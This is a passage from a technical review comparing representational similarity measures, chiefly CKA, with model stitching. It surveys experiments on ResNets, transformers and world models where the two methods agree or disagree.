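where $m$ is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all the activations. $R$, the participation ratio, measures the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and $p$ if it is spread evenly over $p$ directions.

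The limit exists because, after a very large shift, almost all the variance in the copy lies in a single component, which reflects only whether an input moved. CKA then depends on how much of the original variance is between the moved and unmoved inputs, which is very little for most choices of which inputs to move.

An outlier is the special case in which one input is separated from all the rest. Because CKA centres the data, it makes no difference whether that input moves or the others do. With 10,000 images, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier whose original activation had typical length, the CKA between the original activations and the copy approaches $5/9{,}999$, or about 0.0005, as the outlier moves farther away. The activations for the other 9,999 images are unchanged, so if we stitch the copy into the original network with a stitcher that changes nothing, at most one answer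 can change and accuracy can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

A single outlier has to be extreme, however. With the same numbers, and a shift in a direction where the other activations hardly vary, one image has to move about 60 times the typical activation length to lower CKA to 0.5. Davari and colleagues also found that a single point had to move a long way. But if 100 images move together, about 6 times the typical length is enough. Nguyen and colleagues found groups of dominant images with activations of this kind, so this can happen in practice.

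Moving a larger group can change the network's output, depending on the direction. The output stays the same if the next layer gives that direction zero weight. Davari and colleagues tested a harmless shift on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 training images, then shifted the activations of every image in one class in a direction that didn't cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly dropped to near 0. The same classifier, without a stitcher or refitting, still classified more than 90% of both versions correctly.

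They also retrained a whole network to change its CKA values while keeping its outputs the same. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 85.4% for a version trained to minimize CKA between all its layers and 85.5% for a version trained to maximize it. They could also make the grid of CKA values between layers look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy no lower than 85.3%. In the version with high CKA values, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, although the training objective did not specify that method.

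*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) confirms the sensitivity to outliers. It perturbed 2% of the points in synthetic and real representations. As the perturbations grew, CKA eventually fell to near zero, even though the other 98% of the points were identical. The paper recommends measures that use only the order of similarities, not their size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a related theoretical result that two representations can agree on the order of all the distances between inputs and still differ in CKA, because CKA also depends on how the distances are stretched.

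### Scores that fall while the stitched network improves

Csiszárik and colleagues found evidence for a different explanation, which doesn't rely on unusual inputs. Using pairs of ten-layer convolutional networks, they fitted a stitcher at the third layer by direct matching, then trained it further on the task. Over ten runs, the stitched network's loss fell during this further training. The CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own also fell on average, although CKA varied a lot between runs.

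They also tracked $R^2$, the proportion of the receiver's activations that the stitcher reproduces:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert XM-Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y\rVert_F^2}$$

This also fell, as it had to when training started from the least-squares solution. CKA didn't have to fall, so its decline is more informative. CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps, so the training couldn't change it. SVCCA jumped sharply, depending on the truncation step, and on average it didn't track performance.

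The scores in this experiment compare the receiver's activations with the stitcher's output, not with the source's original layer, so they don't show that the two original layers had a low CKA. The experiment does show that the activations that work best for the receiver aren't necessarily the ones most similar to its own. Errors in some directions must hurt the receiver's performance much less than errors in others.

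Another of their experiments supports this. They limited the stitcher to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions and compared the two ways of fitting it. Task-loss matching gave clearly better accuracy for the same number of dimensions. Direct matching favours the directions with the most variance, so it should have done about as well if those directions were also the most useful. This is probably the best evidence in either 2021 paper that ordinarily trained networks have high-variance directions that matter little for their task.

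Csiszárik and colleagues then lowered CKA deliberately. They stitched a ResNet to itself with a stitcher that initially changed nothing, so CKA was 1 and accuracy was that of the original network. They trained the stitcher to keep performing the task, with an added penalty on CKA. After two passes through the data, CKA had fallen below 0.7 while accuracy was essentially unchanged. Even activations from a different network typically score higher than this. When they stitched ResNets trained from different seeds in the normal way, CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own averaged 0.92 over all layers.

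Adversarial cases like this one, and those of Davari and colleagues, prove that a low CKA value doesn't imply a difference in function. But they can't show how often a low value is misleading, because the optimizer searched for activations that ordinary training may never produce. A CKA of 0.7 is also fairly high, so the self-stitching result doesn't explain values near 0. Davari and colleagues say that some of their transformations may not occur in many applications, and that they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA in general. They are most concerned about networks whose training history is unknown, such as models downloaded from public collections.

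### Networks that receive different information

In the cases so far, both networks received the same images. McGuire, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Do Neural Networks Trained with Topological Features Learn Different Internal Representations?*, compared networks trained on raw images with networks trained on persistence images. A persistence image summarizes the connected regions and holes in a picture and how long each lasts as a brightness threshold changes, so it looks nothing like the original. To make the networks comparable, McGuire and colleagues treated the conversion from picture to persistence image as an extra first layer.

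One of their datasets contained only the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 8, and the other contained photographs of banded, bubbly and veined textures. CKA was generally lower between the two types of network than between networks of the same type. In fully connected networks, it rose towards the later layers but remained low.

Stitching showed much smaller differences. In convolutional networks trained on the digits, the lower layers of a persistence-image network were stitched to the upper layers of a raw-image network. At some middle layers, this mixed network's accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of two persistence-image networks stitched together. At one layer of the texture networks, the mixed network was significantly more accurate.

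The 95% confidence intervals for these results come from only three or four pairs of networks, so a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Two persistence-image networks are also an undemanding comparison, because the raw-image networks were more accurate in general. McGuire and colleagues suggest that the raw-image networks' upper layers may have given the mixed combination an advantage.

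The low CKA values probably reflect a real difference in the information the representations contain. A raw-image network can represent a digit's slant or thickness in ways that a persistence image doesn't preserve. But a 0 has one hole, a 1 has none and an 8 has two, so counting holes is enough to tell them apart, and the stitched network can succeed without the other features. Those features are unneeded because the task is so easy. If the task had been to judge the slant of the digits, the same layers might have stitched badly. To explain the success, McGuire and colleagues suggest that raw-image networks may learn something about topology, or that persistence images may retain some information that isn't topological. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

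### Transformers and language models

Recent work has extended stitching to much larger models, but replicating the 2021 findings requires showing that the same layers both stitch well and have low similarity scores.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found that affine stitchers between language models of different sizes from the same family work well enough to transfer tools fitted to one model's activations, such as linear probes, although some of these tools transferred only in specific cases. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) stitched the lower layers of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, to the upper layers of SigLIP2, which was trained on images and their captions. The stitched model did better than either model alone.

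*Represented but misread* exchanged layers between the base version of a language model and a further-trained version without a stitcher, passing the activations on unchanged. All the combinations produced fluent text. But this is a much easier test than stitching networks from different seeds, because the two versions start from the same weights and their units already correspond.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports linear CKA values from 0.595 to 0.881 between text representations from different commercial providers, and interprets them as evidence of substantial shared structure. Bansal and colleagues treated a range of 0.35 to 0.9, which contains all of those values, as evidence that CKA detects a difference. There is no agreed threshold for a low CKA value, so whether a pair of layers counts as a case where stitching and CKA disagree depends partly on the reader's expectations.

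The closest recent work to a direct comparison of the two methods is *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), which compared CKA with stitching in image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It used ordinary test images and artificial ones designed so that the source network represents them the same way as the originals. On the artificial images, CKA could differ considerably from the stitching result. This confirms that the methods can disagree, but not that the disagreement always involves low CKA and good stitching.

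By contrast, *ReStNet* (2025), which builds stitched networks for small devices, found that stitching at layers with higher CKA tended to give better accuracy across all its datasets and pairs of models. The two findings are compatible. Within one pair of networks, CKA may help to pick the best place to stitch, even if layers with low CKA would also have worked.

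## Layers with high similarity scores that fail to stitch

Two layers can also have a high similarity score and fail to stitch. Examples are easy to construct in theory, but few experiments on trained networks show this clearly, partly because "failed" can mean several things. A stitch may work in one direction but not the other. It may fail because the stitcher is too limited or badly fitted, although a better one exists. Or the source may lack information that the receiver needs, in which case no stitcher can help. Experiments on trained networks provide good evidence of one-way failures and badly fitted stitchers. For missing information, most studies measured either similarity or stitching performance, but not both on the same layers.

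### Stitches that work in one direction

Bansal and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 0.25, 1 and 2 times the usual width. Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not vice versa. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

Scores in that range leave room for a lot of missing features. Suppose the wide layer has $n$ independent features of equal variance, and the narrow layer has only $m$ of them. Then

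$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{m}{\sqrt m\,\sqrt n}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

With a CKA of 0.9, the narrow layer lacks 19% of the wide layer's features, and with a CKA of 0.7, it lacks 51%. As in the earlier toy case, a stitcher can drop the extra features but can't recreate them from the narrow layer. If the missing features have less variance than the rest, CKA is even higher for the same number missing.

The number of channels also limits a narrow source network. The standard network has 64 channels in its first layer, the narrowest has 16 and the widest has 128. An affine stitcher can't add dimensions, so stitching the narrowest into the widest could fill at most 16 of the receiver's 128 dimensions at each position. Whether this matters depends on which dimensions the receiver uses. Bansal and colleagues found only a small penalty in the early layers, although CKA was lowest there.

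This is a mild kind of failure, since a narrow source that doesn't improve a wide receiver may still work tolerably well in it.

Language models show a similar asymmetry. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched small Transformers that differed in their activation function, the nonlinear step between a layer's linear operations. The common choice, GeLU, is approximately $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The alternative, SoLU, is $x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$, which shrinks small values and amplifies large ones. Its designers wanted to make individual units easier to interpret.

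Brown and colleagues used a linear stitcher to join models with three or four layers and up to 13 million parameters, then measured how well the stitched models predicted text. At every layer they tried, a SoLU source with a GeLU receiver did worse than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity, so that a SoLU model resembles a narrow network.

They also stitched each model to itself. The ideal stitcher here changes nothing, so any added loss comes from imperfect fitting. Self-stitching worked better for SoLU than for GeLU, and both mixed combinations had higher penalties than GeLU stitched to itself. Imperfect fitting therefore can't explain the whole penalty for mixing the two, but it might explain part of the difference between stitching GeLU into SoLU and the reverse. If stitchers are easier to fit when the receiver is a SoLU model, the GeLU source had an advantage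 unrelated to the information in its layers.

### Stitchers that are too limited or badly fitted

Two layers can have high CKA and still fail to stitch if the stitcher is too limited to undo a rotation between them, as in the shuffled-grid example. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this case on trained networks.

Trained networks provide better evidence about fitting. Csiszárik and colleagues compared least-squares direct matching with task-loss matching on three convolutional designs, averaging over ten runs. Tiny-10, a plain ten-layer network, and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 images, while Inception V1 predicted 40 attributes of celebrity faces. On ResNet-20, task-loss matching gave nearly perfect relative accuracy at most layers, and its lowest was 80%, after the first convolution. Direct matching's accuracy collapsed at several layers, though it did fairly well over roughly the first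 half of ResNet-20's blocks and almost everywhere on Tiny-10.

Both methods fitted a 1×1 convolution, so a good stitcher existed at the layers where direct matching collapsed, but the closest fit wasn't a good stitcher. CKA was probably high at these layers too, since it averaged 0.92 for the stitched ResNets. But the standard deviation was 0.10, and we can't determine the values at the collapsed layers from an average over all layers.

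The closest fit can go wrong. For example, the source and the receiver might each have one unit, and the receiver's upper layers might output "yes" if that unit is positive.

| Image | Source | Receiver | Least-squares stitcher | Source plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −5 | −4.1 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 | −4.1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |

CKA between source and receiver is $92^2/(68\times132)$, or 0.94. The least-squares stitcher multiplies the source by $92/68$, about 1.35, which leaves image 3 on the wrong side of zero. Adding 2 to the source gives four correct answers, but its total squared error is 32, compared with 7.5 for least squares. Most of that error comes from images 1 and 2, where it does no harm because both stay negative. Least squares doesn't take the boundary into account, so it penalizes an error that crosses zero the same as any other error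 of that size. Csiszárik and colleagues make the same point when they call least-squares matching ignorant of decision boundaries.

The same example shows why Csiszárik and colleagues ruled out CKA as an objective for fitting stitchers. Every stitcher $ax+b$ with $a\neq0$ produces activations with a CKA of 0.94 to the receiver's. That includes $-x-2$, which gets all four images wrong.

The gap between the two fitting methods also appears when the stitcher is sparse. Csiszárik and colleagues added a penalty that pushed most of the stitcher's weights to zero, so that each receiver unit depended on only a few source units. When 80 to 90% of the weights were zero, accuracy dropped drastically with direct matching, while task-loss matching still found a meaningful alignment.

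The most limited stitcher passes activations on unchanged, and even when it fails, the result can agree with CKA. Brown and colleagues tested this on BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned, from the same starting weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data. On a harder test, some used syntax, while others relied on overlapping words and failed badly. Exchanging layers between two models of the same type barely reduced accuracy. Between types, accuracy dropped significantly once the source supplied more than three quarters of the layers, and CKA also separated the types in those late layers. The models' units probably still corresponded, so they didn't differ by a large rotation, which CKA would have ignored.

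### Sources that lack information

A source can lack a low-variance feature that the receiver needs and still get a high similarity score, as in the constructed example with variances of 100 and 1.

Ordinary training can also discard information. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to distinguish animals from objects, and others on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% of the labels randomized. They stitched each to a standard CIFAR-10 network. The first half of the layers worked as well as the standard network's own, except in the network trained on completely random labels, but later layers worked less well. This is unsurprising, because a network can separate animals from objects without preserving the difference between cats and dogs up to its output. Bansal and colleagues give no CKA values for these pairs, so we don't know whether CKA would have been high despite the lost information.

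In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) measured CKA but did not test stitching. They trained networks on a series of tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits rotated by different angles. When networks trained on one task at a time, their accuracy on earlier tasks dropped drastically. The researchers used CKA to compare each network's layers after the first task with the same layers after the second and fifth, and the scores barely changed. The scores were about the same for networks that kept training on all the earlier tasks and so didn't forget them. The differences were so small that the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other about which kind of network stayed closer to its state after the first task.

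Mirzadeh and colleagues limit this finding to short training on each task. The distance between the networks' weights didn't track forgetting either, and they offer an explanation for that. If the weights change by $\Delta$ after the first task, the loss on that task rises by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A short step in a steep direction can do more damage than a long step in a flat one. On the rotated digits, the forgetful network had indeed moved in steep directions, and the network trained on both tasks had not. With longer training, neither network started out in a steep direction, yet the first one still forgot. Something similar could happen with activations, since a small change in a direction that the upper layers depend on would hardly affect CKA.

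It is also possible that most of the forgetting happened in the upper layers. If so, the lower layers might still work well when stitched to the upper layers the network had after its first task, and their high CKA scores would have been accurate. Csiszárik and colleagues cite the result as a warning about similarity scores. It is a good reason not to use CKA to predict accuracy, but it doesn't show that any layer would fail to stitch.

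*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that networks can disagree almost entirely because of differences above the layer being compared. The study compared image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations just before the final classifier on all four measures, including CKA and Procrustes distance, but they agreed less often about what was in an image. CKA and the other global measures even showed higher similarity on images that two networks classified differently than on those where they agreed. The study traced the disagreement to the final classifiers. Retraining only these made the networks' predictions more alike, which suggests that the representations had more in common than the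 original outputs indicated. However, on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, CKA on ordinary images did not reliably rise with robustness.

### Features that occur together

The test images can make a similarity score too high. Jones, Springer and colleagues argued in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) that CKA overstates similarity when different features tend to occur in the same images. In a blog post about the work, *a better index of similarity*, Jones gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with a neuron that detects cat tails. Most pictures with ears also have tails, so the neurons fire together. If each layer consisted of only that neuron and the correlation between the two were 0.9, CKA would be 0.81, even though the neurons detect different features.

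To separate such features, Jones and his co-authors made artificial images. They took a seed image and a target image from different classes, such as a toucan and a cat, and adjusted the toucan's pixels step by step until the network's activations just before its final layer were close to those for the cat. In the idealized example, using the tail-detecting network would produce a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat ears, because adding ears wouldn't bring the activations any closer to the target. The ear-detecting network wouldn't respond to this image.

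Across nine network designs trained on ImageNet, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on the artificial ones. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently proposed the same measure, called STIR, in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. Unlike ordinary CKA, STIR depends on which of the two networks generates the images.

The low values may come mostly from differences in how the networks respond to faint patterns that people can't see, rather than to features like ears and tails. Klabunde and colleagues show examples in which the artificial images for ordinary networks look almost identical to the seed. A person would still see a toucan, while the network's activations are close to those for a cat. For robust networks, the artificial images contain visible parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish.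 Similarity on these images rose with robustness on all three datasets.

Neither group stitched the networks, but on ordinary images stitching would probably miss the same difference that CKA misses. If ears and tails nearly always occur together, a stitcher can feed the tail signal into the upper layers of the ear-detecting network, and that network will still recognize cats. The stitch would fail only on images that show one feature without the other. The ear-and-tail problem is therefore a reason to test both methods on unusual images, but it doesn't explain why they would disagree on ordinary ones.

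### World models that share neighbourhoods

Planning is a harder test for a stitched network because small errors can accumulate. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose what to do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models that received visual input from different frozen image encoders, including DINOv2, SigLIP (an earlier version of SigLIP2) and MAE, which learned by reconstructing images.

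Their similarity score is not CKA. It measures how far two representations agree on each state's nearest neighbours:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\lvert\mathcal N_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal N_k^B(i)\rvert}{k}$$

where $\mathcal N_k^A(i)$ contains the $k$ states closest to state $i$ in model A. The score is 1 if the neighbours are always the same and 0 if they never overlap. The arrangement of distant states doesn't matter.

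Li and colleagues stitched the first three layers of one six-layer predictor to the last three of another. They used a small nonlinear network as the stitcher and a second one to convert the output, which gave the source more help than an affine stitcher would. The table gives the planner's success rate on two navigation tasks.

| Source | Receiver | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
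| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Overall, the results suggest that neighbourhood scores and stitching agree. SigLIP and MAE moved closer to DINOv2 during training on most tasks, and most of the stitched combinations could plan. The exception is MAE as a source on Wall. Stitching from MAE to DINOv2 had a success rate of 0.02, compared with 0.42 in the other direction, and the neighbourhood score can't show this difference because it is symmetric. In longer training runs, SigLIP and MAE also had broadly similar neighbourhood scores with DINOv2, but their success rates as sources for DINOv2 on Wall were 0.64 and 0.02.

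Li and colleagues attribute the failure to MAE's weaker planning on Wall. They argue that a small stitcher can't supply missing information, and that errors build up when the model feeds its own predictions back in. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because without stitching the MAE model succeeded on Wall 56% of the time according to the paper's table, or 66% according to its text. Its upper layers receive everything through the first three layers, so the first three must contain enough information for that level of success. The choice of layer may also have put MAE at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues compared three stitching depths for only one pair, with DINOv2 as source and SigLIP as receiver. Success on Wall rose with depth from 30% to 62%, and they used the best depth for every other pair.

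## When successful or failed stitching is misleading

Stitching can overstate or understate how similar two layers are, although Bansal and colleagues trust it over CKA when the two disagree. A stitch can succeed even when the layers have little in common, because the stitcher produces activations that happen to lead to the right answers. It can also fail because training didn't find a stitcher that would have worked.

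### Finding the matching layer

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, stitched together layers from different depths. In small ResNets, accuracy could be high when the source's layer was deeper in its network than the receiver's, even much deeper. This is odd if stitching measures similarity, because the early layers of a classifier tend to be generic and the late ones specialized for the task. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitchers were finding activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but gave similar results.

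Balogh and Jelasity examined this with ten ResNet-18s and ten small Vision Transformers (ViT-Ti), all trained on CIFAR-10. Networks of the same design differed only in their random start. One test was Kornblith and colleagues' sanity check, in which each layer should best match the layer in the same position in another network. Balogh and Jelasity added an easier version, in which each layer should best match itself when compared with all the layers in its own network. For stitching, the best match is the layer with the highest relative accuracy. They compared 8 blocks in each ResNet and 12 in each Transformer, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNets and 8.3% for Transformers.

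| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Different networks, ResNet | Different networks, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
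| Error left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |

The similarity scores were almost certain to pass the test within one network, since any layer has a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0 with itself. Task-loss stitching has no such guarantee. Its training started from the direct matching solution, which passed the test every time, but then moved away from that solution. After training, it rated another layer as the better match in 29 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 91 of 120 for the Transformers.

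Some of these errors probably come from a ceiling effect. Relative accuracy can't rise far above 1, and when many layers score close to 1, tiny differences determine which one ranks first. But layers with very different roles can score as close to perfect as a layer stitched to itself, so we can't use a high relative accuracy to identify which layers are alike.

CKA did best between ResNets, narrowly ahead of the error left after direct matching. It found the right Transformer layer only about a third of the time, but no other measure did better. PWCCA's two results are exactly what choosing the same layer every time would give. However, in the paper's later tests, Balogh and Jelasity computed CKA on flattened activations but treated positions as rows for PWCCA and Procrustes distance. If they did the same here, some of CKA's lead over those two could come from how the data was arranged.

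Balogh and Jelasity recommend stitching with direct matching as a compromise between geometry and function. This is a cautious choice, since direct matching can fail badly at layers where a good stitcher exists. They don't conclude that CKA should replace stitching, partly because CKA was less sensitive than other measures when they compared it with linear probes.

### Activations that the receiver never produces

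To explain why distant layers stitch so well, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether task-loss matching produces out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike any that the receiver computes from ordinary images. They built a separate detector for each layer. Each detector was a full network that learned to classify images from the receiver's own activations at that layer. For an activation $a$, it gives each class $c$ a raw score $z_c(a)$, and these scores combine into an energy:

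$$E(a)=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c(a)}$$

The energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. Balogh and Jelasity then trained the detector further to give low energy to activations from CIFAR-like images and high energy to activations from 300,000 unrelated images. They compared the energies of stitched activations with those of the receiver's own. They reported the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine one. A value of 0.5 means the detector separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them completely.

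With task-loss matching, the separation was complete for most pairs of layers, even though the stitched networks' accuracy was mostly excellent. The activations looked normal only when an early layer was stitched to itself or to its counterpart in another network. Training sometimes produced abnormal activations even when a layer was stitched to itself and the stitcher initially changed nothing. With direct matching, only networks with poor accuracy had abnormal activations. The same thing happened in a ResNet whose layers all had the same grid size, so differences in grid size weren't the cause.

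A stitcher doesn't need to be powerful to do this. Late in a classifier, the activations for each class tend to form a cluster. Suppose there are ten tight clusters, and put their centres in the rows of a matrix $C$. Choose any ten activations for the receiver and put them in the rows of $V$. If the rows of $C$ are linearly independent, then

$$M=C^{+}V\quad\text{gives}\quad CM=V$$

So a linear stitcher can send each class to any activation. The stitched network will get every answer right if the receiver's upper layers classify each of those activations correctly, even if they don't resemble anything the receiver would compute from an image. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom because it must apply the same map at every position.

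A stitch may still be meaningful when its activations look abnormal. The detector is a different network from the receiver, so it may react to changes that don't affect the receiver's upper layers, and such changes shouldn't count in a test of functional similarity. This could be why some matching layers looked abnormal. The argument is weaker when a late layer feeds an early one, because the late layer has probably lost much of the detail that the receiver's early layers normally carry.

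Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two layers are functionally different. This is consistent with their criticism, because training can use any activations that raise accuracy, including abnormal ones. If accuracy stays low even then, a more natural match is unlikely to exist. The argument assumes that training finds a good stitcher whenever one exists.

### Networks that rely on different cues

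Stitching can also succeed when two networks base their decisions on different parts of the image. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that networks can make the same decisions using different information. If one network recognizes birds by their song and another by their appearance, they may agree on every bird and still represent different things. This matters in practice because networks often learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Two networks with the same accuracy can then behave very differently on new data.

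Smith and colleagues controlled the cues by putting handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained ResNet-18s on four versions of these images. In the first, the label was the digit and the colour was random. In the second, the label was the colour and the digit was random. The third had coloured backgrounds with no digit, and in the fourth each digit always had its own colour. They then stitched the networks together, fitting and testing each stitcher on the fourth version, where either the colour or the digit is enough to identify the label. The table shows accuracy on these images when the stitcher comes before the first residual block.

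| What the network learned from | Network alone | As source, with the digit network as receiver | As receiver, with the digit network as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, random colour | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour, random digit | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour, no digit | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Digit and colour together | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |

By the usual standard, the colour networks are fully compatible with the digit network. The result was similar at later layers. These results also undermine Bansal and colleagues' claim that stitching can show which representation is better. Stitching in the early layers of the network that never saw a digit raises the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, while stitching in the digit network's early layers raises the other network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. By the claim's reasoning, each network's early layers should be better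 than the other's. Even stitching the digit network to itself raises accuracy to 99.5%. The stitcher is evidently doing more than aligning two representations, probably because it was trained on images in which colour reveals the correct answer.

A network trained on colour might still pass on a digit's shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on greyscale digits and fitted the stitcher on plain coloured images that contained no digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. The stitcher had learned, for example, to turn red into activations that the receiver classifies as a 0.

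However, a source with random, untrained weights also reached 100% on this task, so the colour network's training explains little of the stitching result. Bansal and colleagues had taken the high penalties for later layers of an untrained source as a sign that the stitcher wasn't learning the task by itself. This check fails on plain colours because even random layers keep the colours well separated.

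Smith and colleagues then removed the source network. They generated a random vector for each class, added noise to make thousands of examples, and fed these to the stitcher as if they were a layer's activations. Stitching still worked with the digit network. They also tried 1,000 random clusters with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the receiver. Accuracy was below 5% when they stitched before either of the first two blocks, 96.6% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onwards. The receiver's accuracy on actual photographs was 76.1%. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, spreading the clusters out lowered accuracy, which supports their explanation that stitching succeeds largely because the classes are well clustered. The algebra for ten tight clusters also predicts this.

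They found the same pattern with networks trained on different tasks. They stitched an ImageNet network to one that identifies ten bird species from images of their songs, then trained the stitcher to match ten classes of photograph to the ten species. Accuracy was 15.4% when they stitched before the first block and 88.4% when they stitched just before the final classifier, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on birdsong. They also stitched a digit network to itself and shifted the labels by one, so that the receiver had to classify every 0 as a 1. This also worked at later layers, but less well at early ones.

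These tests are further from normal practice than the first one. Stitching usually tests whether the receiver can still do its own task, whereas here the birdsong network sorts photographs. Smith and colleagues did this deliberately to exclude leaked information. On the harder tasks, their stitches also succeeded mainly at later layers, where the classes were already separated. A successful stitch just before the final classifier is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent the same things. Success early in a large network is stronger evidence, although the coloured digits show that it can also mislead if the task is easy enough.

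Smith and colleagues got a different result when they stitched a standard ImageNet network, which relies heavily on texture, to a network trained on stylized images whose texture doesn't predict the class. The standard network worked as a source from the third block onwards. With the stylized network as the source, accuracy stayed between 10.6% and 49.2%, well below the receiver's 76.1%. They don't count this as successful detection of a different cue, because the stylized network was less accurate to begin with.

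Smith and colleagues didn't test CKA, but they suggest that the same criticism may apply to other measures. It does apply to CKA when activations are well clustered. Suppose that two networks each collapse ten equally common classes to ten points, all the same distance apart. After centring, the dot product between two images' activations is $s$ if the images belong to the same class and $-s/9$ if they don't, where $s$ depends only on the network's scale. If both networks sort the images into the same ten classes, their matrices of dot products are proportional and CKA is exactly 1, even if one network identifies the classes by colour and the other by shape.

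The choice of images matters more here than the choice of measure. If every digit appears equally often on every background, the colour network's clusters are unrelated to the digit network's, and CKA falls from 1 to 0. A stitcher fitted to predict the digit would also fail on these images, unless the colour network passed on some information about shape.

### Checking what the source can't distinguish

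Researchers can't design images to break a shortcut they don't know about. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg propose generating such images from the source network. They agree with Smith and colleagues that ordinary stitching can mislead, and attribute this to its not accounting for which image changes each network is insensitive to.

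Their method uses identically represented inputs, an idea they take from Nanda and colleagues. For each training image $x$, they start from random pixels and adjust them over 200 steps to make a new image $x'$ that the source represents almost identically:

$$\frac{\lVert f_{\le i}(x')-f_{\le i}(x)\rVert_F}{\lVert f_{\le i}(x)\rVert_F}\le\rho$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. The source's later layers can barely distinguish the two images, but the receiver may see them quite differently.

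Ordinary stitching tests whether the receiver can use the source's activations, which Athanasiadis and colleagues call forward compatibility. They add a backward condition on the inputs that produce those activations. Whenever the source represents two inputs identically, the receiver should respond to them similarly on its own and as part of the stitched network. They test both conditions at once by fitting the stitcher on the artificial images and evaluating the stitched network on ordinary ones.

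For example, suppose the source detects only colour, the receiver detects only shape, and $x$ is a 0 on a red background. A suitable $x'$ could be a red image with no digit. Ordinary stitching trains the stitcher to turn red into the receiver's response to a 0. If the stitcher is trained on $x'$ instead, its target is the receiver's response to an image without a digit, so it will fail on an ordinary 0. If both networks relied on shape, $x'$ would have to contain whatever they detect in a 0, and the target would hardly change.

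This only works if the target comes from the receiver. The label of $x'$ is copied from $x$, so a stitcher trained on labels would learn the same shortcut as before. Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore used three other targets: the receiver's final outputs, its activations at the stitched layer (direct matching), and its activations at several depths from that layer up to just before the classifier. They also trained on labels as a check and got similar results on artificial and ordinary images, which suggests that the artificial images still contained class information.

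The main experiment stitched four kinds of source network to a ResNet-18 receiver trained on CIFAR-10: the same network, a network with a different random start, a SimCLR network, and a network trained on images with added pixels whose colour gave away the class. This last network did only slightly better than chance on normal CIFAR-10 images. The researchers measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's own, which is stricter than comparing overall accuracy. With ordinary stitching at deep layers, all four sources agreed closely with the receiver, including the one that relied on added pixels. With the artificial images, agreement for that source quickly fell to chance.

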